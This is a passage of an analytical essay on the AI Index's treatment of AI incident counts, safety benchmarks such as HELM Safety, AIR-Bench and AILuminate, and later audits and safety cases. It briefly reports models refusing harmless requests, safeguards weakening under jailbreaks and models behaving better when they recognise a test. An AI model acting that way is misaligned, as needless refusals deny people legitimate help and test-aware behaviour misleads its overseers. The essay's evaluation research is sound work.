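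The survey's flat 8% is consistent with the rise in AIID incidents. A deepfake scam that takes a pensioner's money counts as an AIID incident but won't appear in a survey of business leaders. The survey is, however, evidence that AI failures inside companies have not grown at anything like 55% a year.

### How the press used the numbers

Journalists often treated the count as a direct measure of harm. TechRound's article on the 2025 total begins, "Recorded AI related harm reached a new level last year", although AIID also includes near-harms. Wanyoike (2025) mentioned near-harms in *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024*, published in Kenya's *The Star*, but wrote that the "dramatic rise" pointed to growing challenges in deploying AI safely. McGregor similarly goes too far in calling AIID "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world", a description that is hard to reconcile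 with Atherton's warning about clusters.

The AI Index bears some responsibility for this. In the 2023 highlights, the part journalists are most likely to read, Ngo attributed the growth to both wider use of AI and greater awareness of misuse. Reuel kept that explanation in 2024 and 2025 but moved it to the body of the chapter. Stanford HAI dropped it in 2026 and wrote that AIID and the OECD monitor both show "a consistent and sharp increase". The 2024 highlights also illustrated the 2023 count with the sexually explicit deepfakes of Taylor Swift, which spread in January 2024.

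## How was the verdict received, and has later work borne it out?

Larger studies support the AI Index's finding that developers report little about the harms of their models, though these studies don't directly test whether the reported results are comparable. Some journalists mistook the finding for evidence of a lack of testing. Shared tests now cover many companies' models, but different tests can rank the same models differently on safety. The main reforms of late 2026 instead address whether outsiders can check what a developer says about its own systems.

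### Press coverage

VentureBeat wrote that the 2024 edition had found "a troubling lack of standardized testing", although the AI Index had only looked at which results developers published. The headline of ZDNET's *Gen AI training costs soar yet risks are poorly measured* has the same problem, but the article itself explains that the reporting lacked consistency.

Axios' *Responsible AI's yardstick mess* treated the number of tests a developer used as a sign of its "appetite for responsibility testing". It gave Meta "top marks" for using three, although Llama 2 could have done badly on all of them. Nestor Maslej, who edited the 2024 AI Index, was more careful. He told Axios that there was a clear lack of standardisation, "but we don't know why", and suggested that cherry-picking could explain some of it.

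The AI Index was partly responsible for the confusion between testing and reporting. ZDNET quotes its statement that leading developers "primarily test their models against different responsible AI benchmarks", which is about testing. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising the 2025 edition, kept Reuel's caveat that the gaps don't mean developers neglect safety testing.

None of the three news articles quotes a developer. Six months later, some researchers at Google DeepMind, one of the five companies, published their own criticism of safety testing, though not as a reply to the AI Index. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations. They found none for several risks and few for anything other than text. On their account, better reporting would solve only part of the problem, because many of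 the necessary tests didn't exist.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI models, cites the 2026 AI Index's transparency scores as evidence of a field-wide decline, but those scores overstate the decline.

### Tests that outsiders run on everyone's models

The 2025 and 2026 chapters present three shared tests that partly fill the gap. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs HELM Safety, which averages a model's scores on five benchmarks:

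- BBQ, on social bias;
- SimpleSafetyTests, on self-harm, physical harm and child sexual abuse material;
- HarmBench, on requests involving harassment, chemical weapons and misinformation;
- AnthropicRedTeam, on conversations in which someone tries to draw out harmful answers;
- XSTest, on whether a model refuses harmless requests or complies with subtly harmful ones.

In the 2025 edition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 0.977 and OpenAI's o1 second with 0.976. A year later, Stanford HAI reported that most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98, and warned that the benchmarks might no longer show meaningful differences. The warning holds for gaps as small as the one between Claude and o1, but some differences on the chart are still large. Grok 4 scored only 0.84, slightly below 2023's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even within the crowded range, a model at 0.90 is five times as far from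 a perfect score as one at 0.98.

BBQ and HarmBench, which are part of HELM Safety, are also on the AI Index's list of nine responsible-AI benchmarks. Outsiders have therefore run two of the listed tests on Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, whose columns in the 2026 reporting table are blank. Their overall HELM Safety scores were 0.93 and 0.91. The other five models in the table don't appear in the HELM chart, which has only older or smaller models from the same companies. HELM Safety can supply some of the missing results, but not always for the models customers are choosing between.

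AIR-Bench 2024 covers 314 narrow risks taken from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. It measures how often a model refuses risky requests. In the 2025 edition, refusal rates ranged from 25% for DBRX Instruct to 91% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The number of models is 22 in the text but 29 in the chart.) Reuel concluded there was "widespread misalignment" between the models and regulations such as the EU's AI Act. Refusal rates can't establish that much, because refusing a request is not the same as complying with a law. A model that refused everything would also get a perfect score on AIR-Bench, whereas HELM Safety includes XSTest partly to catch needless refusals.

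HELM Safety and AIR-Bench can rank the same two models in opposite orders. On HELM Safety, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.95 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.88. On AIR-Bench, o1-mini refused 45% of requests and Claude 3 Haiku refused 83%. If every developer had reported only HELM Safety, customers could have compared the two models easily but might have drawn the wrong conclusion for their purposes.

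The third test, AILuminate, comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It covers 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and child exploitation, and gives one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". Leading systems scored at least "Good" under normal use. When MLCommons tested systems with jailbreaks, nearly every score fell, some by a full grade or more, though the chapter's highlights say that all of them fell. The jailbreak test was a beta version. Its results are good evidence that safeguards weaken under attack, but they don't help anyone choose a model, because MLCommons replaced the models' names with numbers.

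*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018 and classes the code repositories of 137 as stale. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who build such benchmarks. They often didn't know whether anyone used their work, and said they didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Developers' reluctance to report these tests looks less suspicious if even the people who build safety benchmarks seem to prefer other methods.

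### Larger studies of what developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. They looked for evaluations of bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data workers and content moderators. They scored coverage of each topic from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result properly). Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

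This comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias would contain an evaluation of bias, but they scored developers' release reports on all seven topics and gave a zero for any topic a report didn't mention. Still, the developers' score of 0.77 is low even without the comparison. It probably includes evaluations that developers published later, because the paper's quarterly figures for release reports alone average 0.56.

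Using a much larger sample, the study supports the AI Index's claim that developers report little. It doesn't test whether their results are comparable, since a developer could earn a 3 by describing in detail a private test that nobody else can run. It also leaves out dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and so excludes reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

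Reuel wrote the AI Index's 2024 and 2025 chapters, so this study is not an independent check on them. But she had many co-authors from other institutions, and they released their data. They also call the earlier evidence of fragmented reporting "anecdotal", citing the 2024 AI Index. That description is fair, because the Index's evidence was a table of five models.

Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Meta, for example, reported detailed bias results for its early Llama models but only vague ones for its most recent release. But the average bias score, after falling to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, rose to 1.09 in the third, its highest since early 2023, though the third-quarter average covers only 11 models.

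The team also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. These interviews are better evidence of developers' motives than the reporting tables. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that developers play down bias in the current political climate. Another said that companies report nothing about the environment because they don't want to look bad.

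Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common these motives are, but they are some evidence of selective reporting. They also complicate the AI Index's assurance that developers test more than they report. If developers run some evaluations only when there is a business reason, some results are missing because nobody did the test.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them, and finds that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. The 68% shows how often readers have to trust a developer's account of its own testing. It does not measure how many results are incomparable, because an internal test can still be comparable if the developer uses a public benchmark.

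### Would standard benchmarks solve the problem?

Saturation is one difficulty with Reuel's proposal that developers agree on a set of benchmarks. If they had agreed on HELM Safety's five benchmarks, many would now be reporting nearly identical scores.

Some safety benchmarks partly measure general ability. A developer can improve its SimpleQA score by training a more knowledgeable model, even if the model is no more honest about what it doesn't know. The developer could then present ordinary progress as progress on safety. *Frontier Lag* describes a 2024 Center for AI Safety audit of such "safetywashing", in which claims about safety go beyond the evidence. The objection is much weaker for tests of refusal. Grok 4 is far more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo but did slightly worse on HELM Safety. On AIR-Bench, the small Claude 3 Haiku refused about twice as often as DeepSeek's larger V3.

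The neglect of context is a more serious problem. Rauh and colleagues found that most safety evaluations test the model in isolation from the setting in which people use it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) praises AIR-Bench's broad coverage but criticises it for ignoring context, because each of its tests is a single exchange. A model that refuses one blunt request might still help someone who spreads the request over twenty messages, or cause harm once it can send emails and run code.

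Models may also recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation, under the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Private tests have this problem too, but it is probably worse for public benchmarks because their questions can end up in training data.

The argument for a common measure is that customers and regulators need a way to compare models. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can't easily compare them using a long list of private tests from each company. One of the benchmark builders in *Between Rigor and Reality* also thought safety benchmarks could be used to hold developers to account independently of their own work on models.

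The objections apply mainly to a permanent list of public tests that developers run themselves. An outside body could run the same tests with the same tools on every model, replace tests as they saturate, and keep some questions secret. This would work best for refusals and jailbreaks. Fairness would still need separate tests for separate uses. The disagreement between HELM Safety and AIR-Bench is a good reason to publish several scores rather than one average.

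Another approach is to grade companies rather than models. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic received the highest overall grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI came first for risk assessment, partly because of its "broader evaluation suite". Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had only one tick in the AI Index's 2026 table of responsible-AI benchmarks. The two assessments cover different periods, but the contrast suggests that a company can test widely and still have almost no ticks in that table. The grades allow readers to compare companies' practices, but not how their models behave.

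### Evaluation practice in late 2026

Most third-party evaluations had not included access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). That began to change in November, when OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

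Two reviews of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, show how much the terms can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

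The evaluators had much greater access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take more of the reasoning on trust.

OpenAI is also adopting safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk, similar to documents used in aviation and nuclear power. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research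 to use by staff, and again before release.

In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a law that requires large developers to commission an annual independent audit of their compliance.

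*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that AI companies currently choose and pay their own evaluators, which gives the evaluators a reason to be lenient. It compares this with the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to rate securities before the 2008 financial crisis. One proposed solution is to make companies pay into a common fund that a third party manages.

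These reforms mostly meet a different demand from the AI Index's. A safety case concerns one company's system, and two companies could each make a sound case without running any of the same tests. Audits could reveal whether a developer ran a test and withheld the result, but they would make companies comparable only if auditors asked every company the same questions and published the answers. METR is well placed to do this, having reviewed Anthropic and started work inside OpenAI, but even its two reviews of Anthropic had different terms. DeepSeek and Mistral, which appear in the AI Index's 2026 table, are not among the six companies that agreed to hire auditors.
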